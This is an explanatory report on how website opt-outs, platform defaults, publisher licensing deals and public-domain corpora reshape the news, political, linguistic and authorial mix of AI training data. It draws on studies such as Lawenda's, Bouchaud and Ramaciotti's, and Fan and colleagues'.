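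AI companies differ on whether robots.txt applies when an assistant fetches a page to answer a user's question. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), OpenAI says it may not, Anthropic says its crawlers always respect the file, and xAI's documentation does not address the point. These visits mostly affect answers rather than training text. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) point out in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that a company that trains on its users' conversations could end up training on pages fetched during them, even from sites that refuse its training crawler.

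Opting out does not remove copies that already exist. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt file when it visits, but keeps its older crawls. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled popular sites in FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus selected from Common Crawl for educational quality. In their sample, more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that sites had blocked Common Crawl from visiting by August 2025.

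When a page's owner opts out, the Swiss team behind Apertus, a family of open models, also removes copies of that page from earlier crawls (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). If a newspaper opts out, developers who skip this step keep its old articles and lose only its new ones. Their corpora would grow older, and the mix of authors would change more slowly.

How a developer treats sites whose preferences it hasn't recorded can matter more than how many owners refuse. The Apertus team considered using MINT-1T, a large collection of images with text. Excluding sites that had opted out would remove about 2% of it, while accepting only sites already in the team's robots.txt records would remove about 96%.

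### Platforms that opt out for their customers

In October 2026, Lawenda reached 3,445,751 of the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded. Of these, 45,837, or 1.3%, had opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

To find out who had made these decisions, Lawenda compared the files with web platforms' templates. Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones. Almost all of these came from Shoptet, which hosts online shops. In August or September 2026, Shoptet began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search but disallows AI training, unless the shop owner changes the setting. About 60% of its Czech shops have the line. Without this template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

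Few website owners opt out when they have to do it themselves. The website builder Squarespace has an opt-out setting that is off by default, and 0.19% of its live sites in the study used it. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, refuses AI crawlers by default, and 95.2% of its shops refuse them. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent" because the signal reflects the company's choice more than the owner's.

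The missing Czech text is probably mostly product descriptions, delivery terms and shop blogs. A model trained without it loses some product vocabulary but little evidence of how Czechs think about politics or family. A blog host or forum company that adopted the same default would remove personal opinions on a similar scale. In a language with as few speakers as Czech, one such decision might noticeably narrow the range of views in a corpus.

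Lawenda's main figures are probably too low, because sites that block Common Crawl rarely appear in Common Crawl's lists. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Networks can also block crawlers without leaving a trace in a site's files. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that one large network now blocks AI agents by default from pages with advertisements on new domains.

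### Why the loss of text exceeds the share of sites

Popular sites opt out far more often than others. In the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a widely used popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites worldwide fully blocked GPTBot in 2025, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. They also found that 4.0% of shopping sites blocked it, compared with more than 14% of news and politics sites.

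Large sites supply much more text than small ones, so the share of text lost is greater than the share of sites that refuse. Longpre and colleagues found that in mid-2023, robots.txt files put about 1% of the text in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma off limits to at least one of the organisations they tracked. By April 2024, the figure was 5 to 7%. For the largest news sources, it rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. The steepest rise came just after OpenAI and Google announced names that site owners could list in robots.txt to refuse AI training.

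Longpre and colleagues expected training corpora to shift away from news, forums and social media and toward online shops and organisations' own websites. The corpora would then contain more writing that promotes its author and less argument between people. Forum users have little say in this because the company that runs the forum writes its robots.txt file.

### Reputable news and misinformation

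Opt-out rates differ most between reputable news sites and misinformation sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for accuracy and political leaning. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have a robots.txt file. Across all working sites, the rates were about 58% and 7%.

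In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites studied disallowed at least one AI crawler. By January 2024, half did. Among misinformation sites, the rate had risen only from 4.6% to 9.2% by May 2025. Popularity does not fully explain the gap, since 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that were reachable set no limits on AI crawlers in robots.txt.

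Business models may explain more of the difference in who opts out. A newspaper that sells subscriptions can lose customers if a chatbot repeats its reporting, while a site that exists to spread a message gains from the repetition. Newspaper chains also make one decision for many titles. The three strictest sites in the study, which each refused 54 crawlers, are Arkansas and Tennessee newspapers with the same owner.

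Robots.txt files do not show every refusal, because a server can also block any visitor that uses a crawler's name. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting homepages under two crawler names. ClaudeBot was blocked by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites, and Anthropic-AI by 18.0% and 10.2%. The real gap in access is therefore probably smaller than the gap in robots.txt files. Many misinformation sites may block these names because their hosting company switched the protection on, since only one of the 56 that blocked both names had also refused both in robots.txt.

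### Political leaning, country and language

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from the same organisation to classify 3,668 news outlets by political leaning. They found that 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, had earlier listed GB News, Newsmax, Breitbart and Fox News among the outlets that did not block AI crawlers. Unlike Fox News, the other Murdoch-owned titles did block them.

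The difference between left and right disappears when the researchers classify sites by audience, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Among about 15,200 websites, 18.5% of those with a mixed audience blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly Democratic sites and 7.0% of strongly Republican ones. The political middle opts out most under both methods. In September 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, mixed and partisan sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler at nearly equal rates, 2.6% and 3.0%.

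Partisan text has also become more common in training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that strongly partisan sites' share of the tokens in FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They do not claim that opt-outs caused the increase. They also give much higher growth figures for a different comparison of periods, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

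The researchers also compared the language of partisan and balanced sites. "Immigrant" appeared unusually often with "illegal" on right-leaning sites and with "detention" on left-leaning ones. A shift toward partisan sites would therefore change the associations in a model's training data, though the researchers did not test whether any model's opinions changed.

Opt-outs can remove more material from a large, rich country than from smaller or poorer ones. Fletcher's 2024 factsheet *How many news websites block AI crawlers* covers the most widely used news sites in ten countries at the end of 2023. In the United States, 79% of these sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with only 20% in each of Mexico and Poland. A developer that obeyed those refusals would have lost most of the leading American news sites and kept most of the Mexican ones. The figures are three years old, and the countries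 with low rates may have caught up.

Losses by language follow the same pattern. *Apertus* (2025) reports that removing opted-out sites cut the team's English text from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens (about 8%) and its multilingual text from 47 to 45 trillion (about 4%). Widely used European languages accounted for most of the multilingual loss. Opt-outs have so far slightly raised the share of smaller languages, although a default like Shoptet's can reverse this for a single language within weeks.

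### How refusals change the mix

A simple formula turns opt-out rates into shares of a corpus:

new share = (old share × survival rate) ÷ (the sum of old share × survival rate over all groups)

Suppose misinformation makes up 5% of the news text in a corpus and reputable outlets make up the other 95%. If every site that refuses at least one AI crawler is removed, the survival rate (the fraction of a group's text that remains) is 90.9% for misinformation and 40.0% for reputable news. The removals alone more than double misinformation's share of the news text, to 0.05 × 0.909 ÷ (0.05 × 0.909 + 0.95 × 0.400), or about 10.7%.

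The 60.0% figure is best read as an upper bound. Many sites refuse some crawlers and admit others, so a given developer loses less than that. The table repeats the calculation with the May 2025 rates that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues give for individual crawlers.

| Sites removed | Reputable sites lost | Misinformation sites lost | Misinformation's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those refusing at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% | 10.7% |
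| Those refusing GPTBot | 52.5% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Those refusing CCBot | 48.3% | 3.1% | 9.0% |

Other sites republish articles, so some of a newspaper's text can still end up in training data after the newspaper refuses. Old crawls contain more of it, and developers' quality filters may later remove some of the misinformation. But the rates count sites rather than words, so if the largest reputable outlets refuse most often, more than 60% of reputable text could be lost.

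Across a whole corpus, the main effect of these opt-outs is that a model trains on much less professional journalism, and other kinds of writing fill most of the gap. Longpre and colleagues estimate that news supplies about 11.5% of C4's tokens. If 5% of that news is misinformation and opt-outs come only from reputable news sites, misinformation stays at roughly 0.6% of the corpus, while reputable news falls from about 11% to under 5%.

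### How far the average opinion can move

By the same reasoning, opt-outs can shift the average opinion in a corpus by only a limited amount. Let *f* be the fraction of text removed, *R* the average opinion in that text and *K* the average in the text that developers keep. The removal changes the corpus average from *fR* + (1 − *f*)*K* to *K*, a shift of *f*(*K* − *R*).

Suppose opt-outs remove 8% of the passages on a question. If 30% of the removed passages and 60% of the remaining ones favour a policy, the share in favour rises from 57.6% to 60%, a shift of 2.4 points. The largest possible shift is 8 points, which would happen if every removed passage opposed the policy and every remaining one supported it. Opinions on cars in the city centre moved further in the earlier example, from 70% to about 82%, because 15% of the text was removed and all of it was on one side.

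The average can shift much more for subjects that depend on a few sources. If newspapers supply nearly all the text about a county's budget and 45% of that text disappears, a 30-point difference between the removed and remaining text moves the average by 13.5 points. If a small religious community's only forum opts out, nearly all of the community's own writing may disappear from the training data.

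A small shift in text could also produce a large shift in answers. GPT-6-sol chose the environment every time in the Korean survey test, although only 68% of Koreans did. If a model always gives the majority view, its default opinion could reverse when the share of text supporting a view rises from 49% to 51%. The formula describes the text, but the model's answers may change much more than the text does, or not at all.

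### Training a model with and without opted-out sites

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) compares a model trained on the full FineWeb-Edu corpus with the same model trained on a version without pages from sites that, as of January 2025, refused the AI crawlers on the paper's list.

The second version had 8% fewer tokens. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly news, science and health sites. The overall mix changed little, though the shares of news articles and of science and technology pages fell and the share of personal blogs rose. Fan and colleagues then trained two models, one on each version, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Both models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the comparison tests the effect of the changed mix separately from the effect of having less text.

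Leaving out the opted-out pages barely changed the model's general knowledge. Across ten standard tests, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the one trained without those pages averaged 42.8%. That small lead came from a single test of working out what pronouns refer to. On the other nine tests, the full-corpus model was slightly ahead, at 41.4% to 41.1%. Some of the tests were also too hard for models this small. Both models scored about 20% on commonsense questions with five options, no better than guessing, so that test could not have shown a loss.

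The differences were clearer on Pinocchio, a collection of factual questions. The model trained without opted-out pages was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting claims deliberately altered to mislead. Fan and colleagues think that science and medical sites supply many of the tables and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. If they are right, opt-outs by reputable newspapers could do more harm by making a model worse at rejecting false claims than by exposing it to more misinformation.

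Fan and colleagues then tested what would happen if all news publishers opted out. They removed 1,158 publishers' sites from the smaller corpus, which cut its tokens by about another 4%, and trained a third model. It averaged 42.6% on the general tests. It also did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, where newspapers should help most.

Republishing is a likely reason. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with pages from the *New York Times* website, and 0.267% still did after opted-out sites were removed. The newspaper's wording remained in the corpus because other sites had copied it. Some knowledge was still lost. The score on multiple-choice questions about *Times* articles fell from 28.9% with the full corpus to 27.5% without the opted-out pages.

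Excluding opted-out pages reduced specialist knowledge more than general knowledge. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues trained models on permitted text and added some opted-out pages near the end of training. Only medical pages consistently helped. In a model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, adding them raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%.

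These experiments measured knowledge, not values. Fan and colleagues did not ask their models about immigration, religion or the environment, and no published study appears to have compared opinions in the outputs of two models that differ only in whether opted-out sites were removed from their training data. The reassuring result on news may not apply to values. Many websites repeat a fact, so a model can learn it without training on the newspaper that first reported it, but fewer repeat the newspaper's editorial line or its readers' letters.

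The closest evidence is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), which covers three families of models with separate training corpora. The political lean of the text correlated strongly with the views most of the models expressed, even before post-training. But the researchers also suggest that differences in how developers select text may have little effect on a corpus's overall politics. That would fit the small average shift the formula predicts for an 8% loss, though the researchers did not compare corpora with and without opted-out sites. Asking Fan and colleagues' models the same survey questions would be an inexpensive first test, but models this small may answer too inconsistently to reveal a shift of two or three points.

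## Who gets paid licences, and who is left out

A publisher that has opted out of AI training can still sell its text. Dow Jones, the News Corp company that publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, changed its robots.txt files in May 2026 to refuse every crawler it hasn't approved. It did so to make AI companies negotiate, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026). Developers that pay for a licence can therefore train on some of the news that opt-outs would otherwise remove.

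Licences matter most for text that developers can't get any other way, such as European sites that have opted out, archives behind paywalls and documents that were never online.

### How a licence comes about

A developer that wants to license text usually looks for a large, clean archive with one owner, such as a newspaper group's. The group may hold decades of edited articles in a single database, with dates and authors' names attached, and one agreement covers them all. Before signing, the two sides must agree on what the developer may do with the text, for how long and at what price. They must also exclude anything the owner has no right to sell, such as agency photographs. The owner then hands over the archive or gives the developer access to a feed of new articles.

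*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes a problem with all such sales, which is that buyers can't judge a collection of text without seeing it, but can copy it once they have. Seeing the text also doesn't tell them whether the seller holds the rights. Both problems probably favour well-known owners. A developer knows roughly what the *Financial Times* has published, but would have to pay someone to check the archive of a small local site.

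### Archives too small to license

Suppose a developer spends $50,000 on lawyers' and engineers' time for each contract, whatever the size of the archive, and values text at $1 per thousand words. A contract then pays for itself only if the archive has more than 50 million words, even if the owner charges nothing.

| Owner | Words | Worth to the developer | Left after the cost of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
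| National news group | 5 billion | $5,000,000 | $4,950,000 |
| Regional newspaper | 100 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Town newsletter | 2 million | $2,000 | −$48,000 |
| Novelist with ten books | 1 million | $1,000 | −$49,000 |

A thousand novelists like the one in the last row have together written a billion words, which are worth $1 million to the developer. Signing a separate contract with each novelist would cost $50 million. If a collective body could sign for all of them, the developer would need only one contract.

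The cut-off depends on how much a developer will pay per word. Microsoft reportedly pays HarperCollins $5,000 for each nonfiction book it licenses, or $50 per thousand words for a 100,000-word book. At that price, the cut-off in the example falls to a million words, or ten books, which is still more than most authors write. A developer short of text in a particular language might pay more for it and so accept smaller archives, but there is little sign of this in the public deals.

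Accounts from people in the industry are consistent with a threshold. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that individual creators fall below AI companies' minimum size for a deal. Most news publishers can afford neither a formal deal nor a lawsuit, according to CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog about academic publishing, noted that small and medium-sized publishers had not yet had access to training deals.

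Owners that have signed one licensing deal tend to sign more. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported in November that the publisher of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, which already had contracts with OpenAI and Amazon, had agreed a multi-year deal with Meta. A second deal is probably cheaper because the owner already has a template contract and a working feed. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) warned in October that, for publishers still waiting for a deal, "the line may have stopped moving".

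### Known deals up to late 2026

The table lists 14 of the better-documented deals. Most details come from Everything-PR's tracker, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026), and Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*. Nearly all the prices come from press reports. "Answers" means the buyer may retrieve or display the text when responding to a user.

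| Owner and buyer | Year | Country | Language | Genre | Reported price | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | 2024 | US, UK, Australia | English | News | Over $250m for five years | Training and answers |
| News Corp, Meta | 2026 | US, UK | English | News | Up to $50m a year | Training and answers |
| Reddit, Google | 2024 | US | Mostly English | Forum posts | About $60m a year | Training and search |
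| New York Times, Amazon | 2025 | US | English | News, sport, recipes | $20–25m a year | Training and answers |
| Axel Springer, OpenAI | 2023 | Germany, US | German, English | News | About $13m a year | Training and answers |
| Publisher of the Times of India, OpenAI | 2026 | India | Mainly English | News | About $5m a year, unconfirmed | Not reported |
| Prisa Media, OpenAI | 2024 | Spain | Spanish | News | Undisclosed | Training and answers |
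| Folha de S.Paulo and UOL, OpenAI | 2026 | Brazil | Portuguese | News | Undisclosed | Answers; training not reported |
| Agence France-Presse, Mistral | 2025 | France | French and others | Agency news | Undisclosed | Answers only |
| Wiley, unnamed developer | 2024 | US | English | Academic | $23m | Training |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | 2024 | US | English | Nonfiction books | $5,000 a title | Training |
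| Shutterstock, Amazon | 2024 | US | Not applicable | Images and video | $25–50m | Training |
| SourceAudio, ElevenLabs | 2025 | US | Not reported | Music | $10m | Training |
| Wikimedia Enterprise, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others | 2022–26 | Worldwide | Hundreds | Encyclopedia | Undisclosed | Fast, reliable access to text that is already free to reuse |

All the text deals worth at least $20 million a year went to American companies that publish mainly in English. News Corp also owns HarperCollins, so it is the seller in three of the 14 rows. The reported price for content from the publisher of the *Times of India* is about a tenth of what News Corp gets each year from either OpenAI or Meta.

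Open Data Labs records a language for 25 news deals, of which 16 are in English, three each in German and Spanish, two in Japanese and one in French. This understates the share of English, because *Mexico News Daily*, listed as Spanish, publishes in English. Neither Everything-PR nor Jia and colleagues name any publisher based in Africa.

The deals also favour a narrow set of registers. Most of the licensed writing is by professionals and has been edited to a house style. The informal writing comes mainly from Reddit and the blog platforms Tumblr and WordPress, whose owner reportedly agreed to sell users' posts to OpenAI and Midjourney. Sermons, local newsletters, family letters and dialect writing rarely belong to anyone with a large archive to sell.

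Developers may also license only one publisher from each country. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. In France, it signed with the centre-left *Le Monde* in March 2024. The next French deals on Everything-PR's list are from November 2026, with the conservative *Le Figaro* and the media division of the luxury group LVMH. For more than two and a half years, then, OpenAI's only announced French news partner was a centre-left newspaper.

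### What the public record leaves out

Jia and colleagues found no public price for 57 of the 73 deals they collected. The known prices totalled $677.3 million, and a few large contracts made up most of that. Sources also disagree about individual deals. Everything-PR puts Axel Springer's contract with OpenAI at about $39 million over three years, while Jia and colleagues list it at "20m+".

The permitted use can be just as unclear. OpenAI announced its contract with News Corp in *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), mentioning permission to display articles and "to enhance its products". The Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, reported explicitly that the contract covered training.

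Many licensing contracts never become public. Rob Kelly had counted 91 public deals by June 2026. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) reports a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one, or roughly 4,500 to 9,100 in total. These may be more varied than the public deals, since a company has less reason to announce a small purchase. Kelly heard of one AI company that paid for a database of dog barks. The heavy tilt toward English and news has therefore been found only in announced deals, and private deals could reduce or increase it.

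### The owner who signs and the person who wrote

The company that sells a licence often didn't write the text. Reddit had data licences worth $203 million by early 2024, and the volunteers who wrote the posts received nothing, according to Jia and colleagues. Only six of the 73 deals in their collection mention sharing revenue with creators. They found a published amount for just one, under which HarperCollins authors receive $2,500 per book, half the reported price. At *Le Monde*, journalists get 25% of the revenue from AI deals, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to the strength of their union.

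Publishers differ in whether they ask authors before licensing their books, which is a separate question from whether they pay them. HarperCollins licenses a book only if its author agrees, and Bloomsbury has offered its authors the same choice with a 20% royalty. Wiley's authors could not opt out of its 2024 deals, according to a trade press report that Jia and colleagues cite.

If a publisher can license writers' work without asking them, work by writers who distrust AI companies stays in the corpus, as it does when a developer buys and scans books. A developer that cares only about the breadth of its corpus would therefore prefer to deal with such a publisher.

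Reddit's licence gives AI companies access to the slang, grievances and hobbies of millions of people, which a newspaper archive could not supply. But Reddit, not its users, chooses the buyers. If it sold only to Google and OpenAI and blocked other crawlers, those two companies would train their models on informal writing that their competitors lacked.

Translators have even less control. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, explains that translators usually transfer their economic rights to the client by contract. Agencies or clients also tend to own the "translation memories", databases that pair each sentence of an original with its translation. These are valuable for training because they show a model how a skilled person translated each sentence. An agency can sell its database without asking the translators, who may not learn of the sale.

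A translated text also conveys the original author's opinions in the translator's words. Yamada notes that collections of paired text on the open web come largely from public-sector documents, subtitles and volunteer translations. If a language has little original writing online, a model may learn much of that language's vocabulary from such material. It could then write the language fluently despite having seen few of the speakers' own opinions.

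### Deals that change answers but not the model

Some licences have no effect on a model's training. A retrieval deal only lets a chatbot look up the licensed articles when it answers a question, so the articles stop influencing its answers when the contract ends.

Suppose a user asks whether a city's new rent cap is working. If the chatbot retrieves articles from a newspaper that mostly interviews landlords, its answer may reflect the landlords' view, even if the model's training text was balanced. If the user turns off search and asks again, those articles no longer affect the answer. Retrieval matters less for questions that don't depend on recent events, such as whether lying is ever justified. A chatbot can discuss these without searching, and its answer then depends on its training.

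AI companies that license news can choose which political views their assistants retrieve. In December 2025 Meta licensed real-time content from CNN, *USA Today* and *Le Monde*, and from the conservative American outlets Fox News, the *Daily Caller* and the *Washington Examiner*. Another company could choose a more one-sided set of outlets, and users would find it hard to notice. Different assistants also draw on different newspapers. Amazon's contract lets Alexa use *New York Times* articles, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude.

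Retrieval is a growing part of the market. Kelly counted two deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. Of the 25 news deals for which Open Data Labs gives a language, all are for retrieval only except Prisa Media's deal with OpenAI, which also covers training. By September 2026 Kelly had logged 99 deals and said training was becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

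Some licences still cover training, despite the general shift toward retrieval. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) quotes *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Meta's contract with News Corp lets Meta retrieve new stories and train on archives. In June, Google was reportedly seeking wider rights from publishers, including permission to train (*Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals*, MediaPost, 2026). If the shift toward retrieval continues, new licences will influence what chatbots tell people about the news more than the opinions the underlying models learn.

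### Marketplaces for smaller publishers

Newer schemes try to let buyers license text without negotiating separately with each owner. In Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, a site owner sets a price for each page a crawler requests. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives the price instead of the page, and its operator can then decide whether to pay. This removes most of the fixed cost in the earlier example. If a contract cost $5 to make instead of $50,000, an archive of only 5,000 words would be worth buying.

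Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace pays publishers when AI products use their content. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was to be the first buyer, and the launch partners were the Associated Press, USA Today Co. and the magazine publisher People Inc. Amazon and Factiva, a Dow Jones business, have also moved into marketplaces (Bruell, *Marketplaces Are the Next Frontier in Publisher Deals With AI Companies*). Google runs a separate pilot that covered more than 400 publications by October 2026. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported that some critics doubted it. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) found that the Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft schemes differ in how they pay, how much control owners keep and what they report to owners.

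Really Simple Licensing (RSL) gives site owners a standard file for stating their terms, which can include a price. Owners can also join the RSL Collective, which plans to sell AI companies a single licence for all its members' content. The Collective has about 1,500 media members, including the *Guardian* and Reddit, but the licence was not yet active when the Reuters Institute reported on it in 2026. In November, Yahoo became the first buyer of a collective licence that its promoters compare to Spotify (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Publishers' payments depend on how much of their content the AI product uses and whether it credits the source.

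There is little evidence that small publishers earn much from AI licensing. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, contrasts direct deals of up to $50 million a year, which go mostly to the largest groups, with payments that start at a tenth of a cent per page. If five AI companies each paid that rate to fetch a local newspaper's 20,000 online articles once, the newspaper would earn $100. It would need 50 billion paid requests at that rate to earn $50 million, the most that News Corp can get from Meta in a year.

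People in the business are similarly pessimistic. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, says that News Corp's deal with OpenAI was an exception that other publishers wrongly treat as a baseline. The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026), an interview with Choy Travers of the advertising company Oasy, puts the share of publishers left out of licensing deals at 90%. Travers sells an alternative to licensing, so that figure is best treated as a rough impression.

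Paying by use also rewards writing on popular subjects more than writing on obscure ones. A recipe or a phone review answers a question that thousands of people ask, while a history of one village's chapel may go a year without a request. A marketplace can let the chapel's historian offer the work for sale, but it gives developers no particular reason to buy it.

Bargaining together doesn't guarantee a deal either. DPCMO, which negotiates for almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, had no agreement with OpenAI as of the Reuters Institute's report. In February 2026 it announced a lawsuit against the company, alleging that OpenAI trained on Danish articles until at least the summer of 2024. If so, older OpenAI models learned from Danish journalism without a licence, and the dispute is mainly about payment and what newer models may use.

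### The dispute over requiring licences

*Responsible AI Starts with Licensing* (Kaufman, 2025) argues that developers should generally get an author's consent before training. Kaufman works for the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences on behalf of many publishers at once. He argues that asking first is fair because copyright law normally requires it, and earlier technologies such as the photocopier didn't change that. He also argues that licensing matters for quality, because a drug company that uses AI in its research needs to know that the training text contains final versions of scientific papers and no junk science. Kaufman expects human writing to become more valuable as AI-generated text spreads across the web.

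Kaufman says that licensing already happens, in reply to developers who call it impossible. Since July 2024 the Center's annual licence has covered AI use inside companies, and it reaches hundreds of thousands of users. This is good evidence that one contract can cover many publishers' work. It is weaker evidence about training a general chatbot, because the licence covers companies' internal use of material from publishers that have joined, and nobody has signed up the people who wrote billions of blog posts and comments.

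The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that studies regulation, argued to the British government against requiring licences for AI training. It said a developer would have to find and negotiate with an enormous number of copyright owners, many of whom it could never identify. It also said a single work contributes so little to a model that even a small negotiating cost would exceed its value. ICLE's example is Roald Dahl, whose collected books are a tiny fraction of all English text. ICLE would let developers train freely and give creators stronger rights against outputs that closely resemble their work.

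ICLE also warned that a corpus limited to commercially negotiated text would mostly reflect people with market power. Large English-language companies dominate the known deals, which supports this concern. But the warning applies only if developers can use nothing except what they have licensed, and neither the US rulings so far nor the EU's opt-out rule requires that. Where developers can still use the open web, licensed text adds to it. Kaufman reports that AI developers approach the Center for material that isn't online, which could widen a model's range.

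A longer-term argument for payment comes from Jia and colleagues, who predict that if people aren't paid for their writing, they will produce less of it, leaving developers with smaller and less representative collections. That is plausible for local newspapers, which have to pay reporters, but less so for forum users, who have always written for free. Paying only the largest owners wouldn't help much. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* notes that such deals bring publishers money in hard times but could reduce media diversity by squeezing out publishers without one.

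A large licence skews a corpus more when the developer is allowed to use little else. If a news group supplies 5 billion words, its articles make up 0.05% of a 10-trillion-word corpus drawn mostly from the open web, but 10% of a 50-billion-word corpus that contains only licensed material.

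## What remains when a model is trained only on permitted text

Opt-outs and paid licences change a training corpus, but most of it still comes from the open web. A stricter rule, or a cautious developer, could limit training to text that is in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. Researchers have already built large corpora from such text, so it is possible to examine what they contain and how well models learn from them.

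### Levendowski's argument about legally safe text

Levendowski (2018) argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* that fear of lawsuits pushes developers toward text that is easy to get and unlikely to cause trouble, which she called "biased, low-friction data".

Her main example is a set of 1.6 million emails between employees of Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed amid a fraud investigation. A US regulator put them online in 2003. Copyright still protects some of them, but nobody expects a former Enron employee to sue, so the emails became a standard resource for training spam filters and similar software. Their writers were a narrow group in region, income, race and gender. Researchers have also used the emails to study gender and power at work.

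Books in the public domain carry no legal risk. In 2018 most of them dated from before 1923, when published authors were wealthier, whiter and more Western than they are today. Levendowski imagined a teenager asking an assistant trained only on such books whether she might be queer. The assistant would interpret the word as "strange" or as an insult, and would not recognise "LGBTQ". The American cut-off has since moved forward a year each January and is now 1931, which is still decades too early to change the assistant's answer.

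Wikipedia is recent and openly licensed, but a 2011 survey found that only 8.5% of its editors were women, and another estimate put the figure at 16%. When Levendowski wrote, the article on the American football player Rob Gronkowski had nearly 4,000 words, while Stanleyetta Titus, the first woman admitted to the New York bar, had no article.

Levendowski concluded that fair use could help by letting developers copy protected works, both to dilute the skewed sources and to fill particular gaps. Smaller companies would benefit most, because they can't collect posts from billions of users, as Facebook does, or buy whole archives.

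Fair use would allow developers to train on a broader range of text but wouldn't require them to. Levendowski acknowledges that copyrighted text has its own biases. Her opening example is word2vec, a Google tool that learned word meanings from news articles and paired "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker". Google had licensed articles from news agencies.

In the years that followed, the largest developers trained on the open web and, in some cases, on pirated books, rather than only on legally safe text. Levendowski's description fits the corpora that researchers have since built to avoid legal risk much better than it fits commercial ones.

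### Three corpora built from free text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest of these corpora in English. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual collection of similar size, and *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) covers only German.

| Corpus | Size | Languages | Age of the text | Largest parts | Thin or missing |
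|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources | Mainly English | Centuries-old court opinions to web pages from 2024 | Code, patents, scientific papers | Journalism, blogs, hobbies, recent fiction |
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion tokens in six collections | Nine with at least 10 billion tokens each | Many books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries; recent code and science | Old books and newspapers (44%), government and legal text (20%) | Ordinary web pages, recent fiction and news |
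| German Commons | 155 billion tokens from 41 sources | German | Newspapers from as early as 1671; some recent web text | Old newspapers (47%), public domain literature (32%) | Current news, recent fiction, everyday conversation |

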